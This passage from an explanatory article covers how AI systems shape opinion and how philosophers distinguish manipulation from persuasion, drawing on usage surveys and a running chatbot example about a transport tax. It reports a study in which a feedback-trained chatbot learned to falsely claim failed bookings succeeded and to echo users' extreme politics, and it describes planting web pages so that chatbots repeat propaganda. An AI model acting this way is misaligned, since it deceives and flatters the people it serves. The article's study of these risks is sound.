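# Manipulation, disinformation and opinion formation by AI systems: definitions and regulation

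## The ways AI systems influence what people believe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help form public opinion. Campaigners write messages with them, voters ask them about candidates, and search engines place AI-written summaries above their links. Much of this influence is ordinary persuasion, like that of teachers, newspapers and politicians. Some of it deceives people, and some bypasses their judgement, which is usually called manipulation. Governments and AI companies have begun to write rules against manipulation that leave persuasion alone. These rules can work only if people can tell the two apart, and researchers disagree about how well they can.

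### Language models and recommender systems

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are language models that people use through a chat window.

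After this first stage of training, a model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves in conversation. Typically, people write examples of good replies, and then people or other models compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Training then makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. Whoever writes the instructions for these comparisons influences how the model will discuss topics such as abortion or immigration.

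An organisation that offers a chatbot to the public (the deployer, which may or may not have trained the model) can steer the model further without more training by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually cannot see. The model computes its reply from both the system prompt and the user's message, so one line telling it not to recommend candidates can affect every conversation. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the model's input, so an answer about last night's debate may rely on pages published after training ended.

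Recommender systems choose and order existing content, such as posts, videos or news stories. They use a user's past behaviour to estimate how likely that user is to click on, watch or share each item, then put the highest-scoring items at the top. Most social media feeds work this way.

### Tool, conversation partner and filter

When used as a tool, an AI system produces content for someone trying to influence others, and the audience sees only that content. Researchers at the Scottish Election Study (2026) cite a case from Ireland in 2025, when a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated imitation of a real person) falsely showed a presidential candidate withdrawing from the race days before the vote.

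As a conversation partner, an AI system fits its replies to what the person tells it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who went through her primary ballot with Claude, which gave her links to voter guides and an account of each race. In the mayoral race, she wanted to know how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who briefly looked likely to finish in the top two. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Bass and Raman both advanced. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that by October, voters in the midterm elections were also asking chatbots to research their ballots and help them choose.

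An AI system acts as a filter when it selects or summarises what people see. Google's AI Overviews, for example, are summaries that appear at the top of many of its search results. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) compared British searches about the war in Iran. A search for the latest news brought up a row of stories from news organisations, because Google switches the summaries off for many queries about breaking news, while a search for background could bring up an AI summary. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, argues that such systems affect both which facts reach people and how people understand an issue, because a summary has to frame its subject.

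One product can fill all three roles. Hendrix (2026) noted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that people use chatbots both to find election information and to create it. The Los Angeles voter had a conversation with Claude, which also filtered information for her by choosing which guides to link. The Reuters Institute found that among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable.

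The roles are still worth separating because different people are responsible for the result in each. Someone made the Irish video, but the Los Angeles case could have happened without anyone at Anthropic having a view on who should be mayor.

### Where a slant comes from

A slant is a consistent tilt towards one side in what an answer or a feed includes, leaves out or stresses, so an answer can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true.

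The user often supplies the slant. Someone who asks for a speech against a new tax will get a one-sided speech, and has no reason to complain. The Los Angeles voter's wish to stop one candidate likewise gave the conversation a direction before Claude wrote anything about the mayoral race. Users can also slant an answer without noticing, through a leading question or what a chatbot has stored about them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that highly personalised answers may reinforce what people already believe, though it adds that chatbots can also show them a wider range of views.

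The deployer's system prompt is harder for the user to spot. Suppose a political party puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to steer every conversation towards crime, an issue on which the party polls well. A visitor who asks about schools gets a fair answer that ends with a remark about crime, and has no way of knowing that every other visitor got the same remark. A deployer would also use a system prompt to tell a chatbot to stay neutral, so hidden instructions don't prove bad intent.

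Training choices have wider effects, because they carry over into every product built on the model. A developer decides which texts to train on and which replies count as better. If the people comparing replies regard one side's position on a disputed question as common sense, they will tend to prefer replies that treat it that way, and post-training will make such replies more frequent, whether or not the developer intends or notices this.

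Third parties can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing material for it to find. A government or lobby group can put out dozens of pages promoting its version of events, preferably on a subject that little else has been written about. When a user asks about that subject, the search brings up these pages and the model summarises them in its usual even tone. The user, who might have distrusted the original website, reads its claims in the chatbot's words. This technique is useful for covert campaigns to shape opinion, which specialists call influence operations.

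A slant can also arise without anyone choosing it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. The first is imitation, in which language models learn manipulative techniques from human writing that uses them. The second is optimisation for human feedback, such as clicks, approval or viewing time. For example, a recommender that maximises engagement may steer users into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have already spent hours on.

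At each step, a recommender system takes in the user's current state (tastes, mood, beliefs), chooses some posts and receives a reward, say 1 for a click and 0 for none. If the system maximises only the next reward, its best policy is to show whatever the user already likes. If it maximises the total reward over time, it can also benefit from showing posts that change the user's state, because some states yield more clicks later. For example, a user might click on one political post in ten. A week of angry posts might earn few clicks at first but leave the user clicking on three in ten for months. Showing those posts would increase the total reward, so the system could make the user angrier without anyone at the company intending it.

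Carroll and colleagues say that such a system has an incentive to change its users, by which they mean only that doing so would raise its reward in training. This does not show that the system will change them. With too little data or training, it may never discover a strategy that raises its reward, and a system with little power over its users gains nothing by trying. Carroll and colleagues concluded that without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable ways to measure it, nobody could rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people against their designers' intentions.

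Neglect is another possibility. After the think tank Demos tested chatbots and found errors in their answers about the 2026 Scottish election, the newsletter Anchor Change guessed that the companies had not given that election enough priority to prepare their models for it.

These causes are hard to distinguish by reading the answer. An answer that omits a candidate's best argument could result from a leading question, a line in the system prompt, a rater's political views, a planted web page or chance. A regulator who wanted to correct it would have to go to a different party in each case.

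### How many people use chatbots, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots and 24% use them every day. In 2024, 33% of adults used chatbots, although Pew asked the question a little differently then. Looking for information is the most common use on Pew's list, at 42% of all adults.

Getting news is a less common use of chatbots, and the figures depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In the February survey, 13% reported using chatbots to get news. In August, Pew offered a scale from "often" to "never". Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reported that 15% chose "often" or "sometimes", up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% chose "rarely", so about a third of adults get at least some news this way. Only 1% prefer it to other ways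 of getting news. Internationally, the Reuters Institute put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% in 2025.

Even fewer people use chatbots for information about elections, at least in the United States. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, shortly before the midterms, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections. According to a local news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of these users wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is roughly 3% of all adults. The percentages for chatbot users are based on 427 people and have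 a margin of error of almost six percentage points.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) polled 1,000 US adults, and 56% said they never use chatbots to get information about politics. Up to 44% therefore do so at least occasionally.

British figures are higher than Pew's 8%. In a Demos poll reported by Local Government Lawyer, one in five UK adults had used a chatbot or an AI search tool to look up something about the local and devolved elections of May 2026. Opinium, which ran the poll, surveyed 2,005 adults online in the week before the vote (*AI, elections and online misinformation*). Part of the gap with Pew must arise because Pew asked only about chatbots, while Demos included AI search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimated that no more than 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI to inform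 their choice in the 2024 general election.

*From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) found that 71% of respondents in Scotland had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the 2026 election. But 7% had used one to help decide whom to vote for, including 13% of those aged 16 to 24. That many people could affect the result of a close contest if the advice favoured one side and they followed it, though the survey did not measure whether they followed it.

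AI reaches many more people as a filter of information than as a conversation partner. In August, 77% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 2026). Most of these summaries are presumably not about politics, but they appear whether or not the user wants them, whereas a person has to decide to ask a chatbot about an election.

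In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults, 9% were very or extremely confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49% had little or no confidence in it. Trust is higher among people who use AI. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

### The basic vocabulary

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Rational persuasion does this with relevant reasons and evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Deception causes false beliefs. Coercion compels a person by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. A nudge changes how options are presented, for example by making one the default, without removing any or changing their cost much. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever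 the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive or to gain by it. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's ability to judge and choose, though scholars disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative.

A small change in the facts can change which of these terms applies to a message. Suppose a chatbot tells an elderly voter that the queues at her polling station are long and that she could vote by post. If this is true and she is free to ignore it, the chatbot has given her a good reason to vote by post. If the queues are short and the chatbot has made a mistake, this is misinformation. If a party worker wrote the false claim into the system prompt, hoping that the voter would miss the postal voting deadline, it is disinformation. A chatbot that only lists postal voting first among her options is nudging her. The hardest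 case to classify is one in which everything the chatbot says is true, but it has inferred from her earlier messages that she is afraid of crowds and keeps mentioning crowds until she gives up on going.

Whether influence is called persuasion or manipulation has legal consequences. Election campaigns consist largely of persuasion, which democracies protect as free speech, but the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. A ban that treated every appeal to emotion as manipulation would outlaw most campaign speeches. Requiring proof of intent, however, would mean the ban did not cover a recommender system that had learned to make its users angry without anyone planning it.

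## Accounts of manipulation and how they separate it from persuasion

Philosophers have been trying to define manipulation since the 1970s and still disagree, partly because the word covers such varied behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), by Robert Noggle, lists charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgement. Some of these trick people and others wear them down, and it isn't obvious what the two have in common. The article also separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when and why it is wrong. A legislature that wants to ban manipulation has to answer both, because it must tell people what is prohibited and justify prohibiting it.

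Suppose a city is about to vote on a tax to pay for public transport. A voter asks a chatbot what the tax would do. The chatbot's operator has told it, in a system prompt she can't see, to win support for the tax. The chatbot truthfully tells her that the tax would pay for more frequent buses, a new tram line and cheaper fares for pensioners, but doesn't mention that it would cost her household £300 a year.

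### Hidden influence

If a friend who favoured the tax told the voter the same things, few people would call it manipulation, because the voter knows where her friend stands and can allow for it. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) bases its account on this difference, defining manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it, or if it defeats an assumption people can normally rely on and so keeps them from noticing it. Rational persuasion is open, because the persuader offers reasons or incentives and the other person decides. Coercion is also open, because a threat works only on someone who understands it. A person who hands her purse to a robber can explain afterwards why she did it, whereas the target of manipulation either can't explain her action or leaves out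 an important cause.

Two cases about drinking support the account. In one, you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. In the other, different friends hear that you plan an evening of drinking, which you agree is a bad idea. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated you, even though they did you good. You knew what the first group was doing and could have resisted, whereas the articles influenced you without your knowing that anyone was trying to change what you did that evening.

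Nobody knows everything that influences them, so Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden only if the person lacks a roughly correct idea of it. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet understands that the health authorities want to put her off smoking, and she doesn't need to know the psychology behind it. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden. Similarly, the voter thinks the chatbot is there to answer questions and has no reason to suspect that it is campaigning, so on this account the operator is manipulating her with true statements.

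The usual counterexample is an open guilt trip. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Most people would call this manipulative, even though Janice may know exactly what her father is doing and why.

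Susser and colleagues reply that such cases aren't manipulation. If Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her. If she could, she gave in to a bad reason, but the decision was still hers. This reply is consistent, but it excludes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are among the first examples of manipulation people think of. Coercion and bad reasons also don't seem to cover every case. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a woman who flirts with a shop assistant to make her boyfriend jealous. He knows why she is doing it but feels jealous anyway. She hasn't forced him to do anything, and he hasn't accepted a bad reason.

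Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation must be hidden, a trick no longer counts as manipulation when the target sees through it, so what the manipulator has done depends on how alert the target is. He worries that governments would then prefer teaching the public to spot tricks over restraining the people who use them. Susser and colleagues can answer most of this. They count only successful attempts as manipulation in the strict sense, but because success is hard to prove, they focus on "manipulative practices", which are strategies that could reasonably be expected to manipulate people. An operator who hides its aim engages in such a practice whether or not a particular voter notices.

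### Influence that does not engage reflection

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opens *Manipulation* (2025) with an experiment that fits this idea well. In 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each group went on to write fewer posts of the kind it had seen less of. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through social networks. However, they had observed only how people posted, and someone may write in a gloomier tone to match her friends without feeling any gloomier. The result still alarmed the public because it suggested that a platform could deliberately make its users sadder or angrier.

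Under Sunstein's 2016 definition, an attempt to influence people is manipulative in so far as it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". Facebook's feed experiment threatened nobody and changed only which posts people saw, but it made no appeal to reflection. The transport-tax answer is less clear, because it gives the voter three relevant facts to reflect on but withholds a fourth that she needs to weigh them properly. Sunstein's definition allows for degrees, so one can call the answer somewhat manipulative, but a judge would still have to decide how much manipulation is too much.

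Emotional appeals are a problem for accounts that define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Pictures of diseased lungs discourage smoking by frightening people, even when smokers learn no new facts from them. A parent who asks a child to imagine being the one left out of the game also appeals to the child's feelings. Neither seems manipulative, because the feeling helps the person take in something important. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that much ordinary influence bypasses reason, such as smiling at a clerk, dressing well for an interview or patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder.

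One reply is to count fitting emotions as part of good reasoning. But the account then needs a way to distinguish fitting emotions from unfitting ones, which is close to the question it was meant to answer. Sunstein's test cases include a cigarette packet with frightening warnings and a campaign advertisement that shows an opponent's ugliest photographs to terrifying music, with accurate quotations taken out of context. Both rely on fear, so something else has to separate them.

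Because his definition includes the word "sufficiently", Sunstein can also reply that a smile or a warning label may engage reflection as much as the situation calls for. Susser and colleagues object that this turns the definition into a moral judgement. They use the example of police who secretly influence a kidnapper in order to free a hostage. Sunstein regards this as manipulation that may be justified. But if it is justified, the police presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they should have, so by the definition they didn't manipulate him. Cohen likewise thinks that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing customs, which no definition can list.

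### Trickery

Noggle's account, first published in 1996, explains what is wrong with the campaign advertisement. He starts from norms for mental states. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulation is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". The warning label helps smokers meet the norm for emotions, because fear of lung cancer fits the danger of smoking. The advertisement leads voters to violate it, because it makes them terrified of a rival candidate who has done nothing terrible.

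*The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) uses Shakespeare's Iago as the model of a manipulator. Iago plants Desdemona's handkerchief so that Othello will find it and believe she has been unfaithful. This fits Noggle's account, because Othello ends up with a false belief and, as a result, groundless jealousy. The Facebook experiment is harder to classify this way. A user who saw more sad posts was responding to things people had really written, but the selection could have given her a mistaken impression of how her friends were doing.

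In Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of norms as the manipulator sees them. Whether the transport tax message is manipulative therefore depends on what the operator thinks of the £300 cost. An operator who knows that the cost matters and leaves it out is manipulating the voter. An enthusiast who sincerely thinks £300 is too trivial to mention isn't, even though the chatbot tells the voter the same thing. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the enthusiast also manipulates her if the cost is relevant. Dunstan, who defends Noggle's account, extends it to include what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. This covers an operator who has never asked whether its messages give a fair picture.

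Cohen argues that a person can manipulate someone without causing any faulty mental state. In one of his cases, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, and Gabby is indifferent between them. Rather than risk asking outright, Daphne gives Gabby good reasons to choose B, then, once Gabby is used to B, to move to C, and finally to move to D. Gabby reasons well at every step and ends up with an option she would have been happy with from the start. In Cohen's view, Daphne has still manipulated her by steering her choices towards the option Daphne wanted.

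A defender of Noggle could answer that Gabby did make a mistake, because she thought she was making three separate choices when Daphne had planned them as one. That may be right, but this mistake is about Daphne's plan rather than the options, which brings the trickery account much closer to the hidden-influence account.

### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Faden and colleagues class such cases as manipulation, which falls between persuasion and coercion. The doctor hasn't persuaded him with reasons, but he could still refuse. The philosopher Joel Feinberg put methods of influence on a spectrum of force from outright compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation towards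 the milder end.

The pressure account explains why the guilt trip is manipulative, which the hidden-influence account could not do: Janice's father made it painful for her to go. But it gives no grounds for calling the chatbot in the transport-tax case manipulative, because the voter is comfortable whichever way she votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several, so the chatbot case is not an objection to their view.

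A more serious difficulty is that the amount of pressure doesn't match the labels "coercion" and "manipulation". Cohen imagines a gang member who stops you in an alley and threatens to beat you up unless you give him your shoes, and a rich man who likes to toy with people and offers you a million dollars for the same shoes on the spot. You might find the offer much harder to refuse than the threat. Still, most people would say that the gang member coerced you and that the rich man, if anything, manipulated you.

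Noggle replies, in a 2025 version of his theory, that pressure is manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgement, however strong or weak it is. An example is someone who agrees to a bad plan just to end the nagging. This would also unite his account, because trickery and pressure would both work by causing mistakes. Cohen answers with a counterexample about a family camping trip. You don't want to go, but your partner calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You now judge, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. Cohen concludes that your partner has manipulated you by pressure even though you have made no mistake.

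### Careless influence

Klenk moves the test from the target to the influencer. On his account, a person acts manipulatively towards someone else if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The person uses some method to get the other to do, think or feel a certain thing.
2. The person doesn't care whether the method shows the other what reasons there are for it.

Under the second condition, a manipulator may well care whether you have good reasons. A parent who tricks a toddler into wearing a coat knows that it is cold outside, but doesn't care whether the trick helps the child see this. Klenk suggests testing whether an influence was careless by asking whether the influencer would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons.

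In one of his cases, Zaire works in online marketing and knows all about targeted advertising. As she approaches 30, she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products online. She had no plans to have children and understands exactly why she is seeing the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Although nothing is hidden from her, the advertisers don't care whether their pictures of babies help her decide if she should have a child.

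In the transport-tax case, the operator ordered the chatbot to win support by whatever means. The chatbot's influence was careless because it mentioned buses and trams for their power to win votes, and would have used an empty slogan if slogans worked better. Leaving out the £300 cost does not affect this verdict, because Klenk's condition concerns reasons for what the influencer wants, not reasons against it. An operator who chose the same three facts because they are the real case for the tax, and left out the cost, would still meet Klenk's condition. This seems a weakness in any account meant for politics, where so much depends on what a speaker leaves out.

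The account is also too broad. Suppose a shop advertises a kettle with its true price and capacity, but only because that sells kettles, and the owner would use a photograph of a kitten instead if it sold more. The definition makes this honest advertisement manipulative. Klenk accepts that a great many sales would count, but replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition and that a separate moral theory is needed to determine which manipulation is wrong. This reply defends the definition, but anyone drafting a ban would still need a second test to exempt the kettle advertisement, and that test would largely determine what the ban covered.

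### Cohen's argument that no combination works

Cohen argues that combining these accounts also fails, although each handles some cases well. He first shows that manipulation can't be defined in terms of any one of rational persuasion, deception or coercion. In a case he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who has said that without God he would have no reason to live. James gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, and Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. Cohen concludes that one can manipulate a person whose reason is working perfectly.

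Cohen argues against using either coercion or deception as the test for manipulation. Manipulation can occur without deception. Cohen cites research in which people who asked to jump the queue for a photocopier did better if they gave a reason, even when the reason was only that they had to make some copies. Using that knowledge to get ahead is manipulative, even though every word of the request is true. Deception can also occur without manipulation. A man in a bad mood who wants to be left alone falsely tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market. This is a lie but not manipulation, because he isn't trying to get the stranger to do anything for him.

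Calling manipulation a mixture of the three doesn't explain which mixtures count or why. Manipulation can't require both trickery and pressure, because some cases involve only peer pressure and others only misdirection. Defining it as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle's theory of mistakes offers a reason, but Cohen thinks the camping trip example refutes the theory.

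Cohen also has an argument that would apply even to definitions not yet proposed. Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet people useful to her career, while privately hoping that she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen does not consider this manipulation. In a second version, Dina is attracted to David, who knows it, and he brings up the party himself. He gives her the same true reason with the same private hope, but Cohen considers this manipulation. The two cases differ because of who started the conversation and the relationship between the two people. Cohen infers that people need a practical grasp of manipulation before they can apply any definition of it.

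The voter resembles Dina in the first version because she too was the one who asked. But the voter thought she was asking a source of information, and David never pretended to be one.

Cohen proposes that manipulation is a cluster concept. An influence may exploit weaknesses, lack openness, intrude on the target's mind, have effects the target doesn't want, or depart from what people expect in the situation. The more of these features it has, and the more strongly it has them, the more clearly it is manipulation, but no particular set is required and no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. If Cohen is right, every rule against manipulation will have many borderline cases.

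Some scholars doubt that an exact definition of manipulation matters much. Barnhill, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, suggests that people who call some online influence manipulative should say which feature of it worries them and ask whether that feature is a problem. Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for this purpose. A law could, for instance, forbid secret instructions to AI systems to campaign without defining manipulation at all.

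### Four changes to the transport-tax case

Small changes to the example bring out where the accounts part company. Each of the following changes one thing and leaves the rest of the original case as it was:

- **Disclosure:** a notice above the chat window states that the operator supports the tax and has told the chatbot to argue for it.
- **Falsehood:** the chatbot adds that the tax will end after five years, which the operator knows to be untrue.
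- **Guilt:** the chatbot adds that if the voter says no, she will be leaving her disabled neighbours stranded.
- **Training:** the operator gave no instruction. The chatbot leaves out the cost because the people who compared replies during post-training tended to prefer favourable answers about public transport.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Too little appeal to reflection | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
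|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Yes | To some degree | Yes, if the operator thinks the cost matters | No | Yes |
| Disclosure | No | To a lesser degree | As in the original | No | Yes |
| Falsehood | Yes | To some degree, and it is also a lie | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guilt | Yes, because the goal is still secret | More than in the original, unless the guilt is fitting | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved or the cost matters | Yes | Yes |
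| Training | No, because nobody intended it | Doubtful | No, because nobody attempted it | No | Not unless a developer's lack of care is enough |

The accounts come closest to agreement when the chatbot adds guilt, since the operator is not fully cleared of manipulation under any of them. They differ most over disclosure. Under the hidden-influence account, one honest notice turns manipulation into persuasion, because the voter then knows she is hearing from a campaigner and can ask about the cost. Under the carelessness account, the notice changes nothing, because the operator still doesn't care whether she sees any reasons. The trickery account falls in between. The operator may still hope she overlooks the £300, though the notice makes this less likely.

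The accounts would also disagree about the appeal to guilt if it came with a notice. It would not be manipulation under the hidden-influence account, but it would be under the pressure account. Under the trickery account, the answer depends on whether the voter ought to feel guilty. If the neighbours really would be stranded, a little guilt might be the right response.

The last row is difficult for all the accounts. The voter reads the same words as in the original case and knows just as little about the cost, but most of the accounts don't count the chatbot's message as manipulation because they require an intention behind it. Whether an AI system could itself have such an intention is a separate question.

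A regulator would also need different evidence under each account. To show hidden influence, it could compare the system prompt with what the operator told users. To show pressure, it could read the conversation. Under Noggle's original version, it would need evidence of what the operator believed about the cost, and under Klenk's, evidence of what the operator would have done if empty slogans had worked better. Under Sunstein's definition, the regulator might easily establish the facts, but it would have to defend its view of how much reflection is enough.

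### The argument from autonomy

People usually object to manipulation on the ground that it violates autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, call this a deeper harm than any economic loss. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a claim to make their own decisions, and others should not undermine their ability to do so.
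2. To decide autonomously, a person must be able to deliberate competently and to endorse, on reflection, the reasons for which she acts.
3. A hidden influence interferes with both. She can't take account of something she doesn't know about, and the reasons that moved her turn out to be partly someone else's.
4. Manipulation is hidden influence.
5. Manipulation therefore undermines autonomy, and to that extent it is wrong, although other considerations may outweigh the wrong.

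Susser and colleagues add that democratic institutions are supposed to reflect decisions that citizens have made autonomously, so manipulating voters damages those institutions as well as the voters.

Premise 4 is the hidden-influence account, so anyone who thinks that Janice's father manipulated her will reject it. Defenders of the trickery and pressure accounts can try to replace it with their own definitions, but they would then have to change premise 3 too and argue that false beliefs, unfitting emotions or painful pressure also leave people less able to pursue their own ends. The argument fails with Klenk's definition, because the honest kettle advertisement is careless but does not reduce the customer's autonomy.

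The philosopher Sarah Buss rejects premise 3. She argues that a manipulator relies on the target to make a choice rather than taking that choice away. She also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't want to be free of all manipulation, which plays a part in romance, for example. The first point assumes that making a choice is enough for autonomy. A traveller deliberately sent to the wrong platform still chooses which train to board, but is less able to get where she has decided to go. The second point is stronger, though it may show only that people consent to some kinds of manipulation.

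Manipulation that benefits its target raises a different problem for the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Suppose Tonya decides, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner. When she begins to waver, her friend Irving uses a guilt trip to stop her going back. He has helped her carry out her own considered decision, so it is hard to say that he has undermined her autonomy. Even so, it would have been better if he could have helped her without manipulating her. If that is right, something was wrong with what he did, and a loss of autonomy can't explain it.

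A defender of the argument could deny that Irving did anything wrong, or say that he interfered with Tonya's autonomy that evening to protect it over the following years. The second answer would explain why the guilt trip was regrettable but still right. It won't satisfy people who think it wrong to override someone's choice now for the sake of her freedom later. The philosopher Massimo Renzo instead argues that by making sure Tonya achieves her goal, Irving treats her as someone who isn't free to decide whether to pursue it, and so imposes an end of his own on her, even though that end is her success.

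The voter could also benefit from the transport tax if, for example, she takes the bus every day and would save far more than the £300 a year it costs her. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, the operator would then have done nothing wrong. Under the autonomy argument, the operator still wronged her, because it was for her to decide whether better buses are worth £300 a year. The operator also can't defend itself as Irving can, because he helped Tonya stick to a decision she had already made, while the voter was still making up her mind.

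## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most of the accounts cleared the chatbot that left out the £300 cost only because of its training, since nobody had set out to mislead the voter. That verdict rests on a short argument:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. Therefore AI systems do not manipulate anyone, and only the people who use them do.

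This works well for the operator with the secret system prompt, who had the intention that the chatbot lacked. But the premises don't guarantee that there is always such a person. In an example from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, judging interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of every political leaning far-right videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are repelled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this. If both premises are true, nobody and nothing manipulated these viewers, so anyone who finds that hard to believe has to give up at least one premise.

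### Two senses of intention

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way a mental state, such as a belief about buses, can be about something. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models lack intentionality in this sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the reply that a model's words can be about things because the model produces them by matching its internal states to the world. It responds that this, even if right, doesn't show that the model does the matching intentionally.

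Premise 2 may well be true in this demanding sense. But for judging influence, it matters more whether a system produces an output because of its effect on people, which it could do without any inner life. The legal theorist Antony Duff held that someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes her act might produce it, and acts because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies this to programs that learn from rewards but don't plan ahead. A reward for the result takes the place of wanting it, and a history of training that made the act more frequent because it led to the result takes the place of belief. The paper admits that this may stretch "belief" too far, since such a program has no model of what its act will lead to.

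### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems without assuming the systems have minds. They ask whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts as if it intended to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A recommender trained on engagement and a chatbot trained on its users' approval illustrate how one might answer each question.

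Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built chatbots of the second kind. They had other models play users who gave a small language model a thumbs up or down, and retrained it on this feedback over several rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. They tended to give a thumbs down if the chatbot mentioned the error. It learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to put them off the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

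**Incentive.** An investigator checks whether influencing people would raise the system's reward in training by drawing a diagram of what affects what and looking for a path from the system's output to its reward that runs through the person. For the recommender, the path runs from angry posts to the user's mood, then to later clicks. For the booking chatbot, it runs from the reply to the user's belief that she has a ticket, then to the thumbs up. The company usually has the information needed to draw the diagram.

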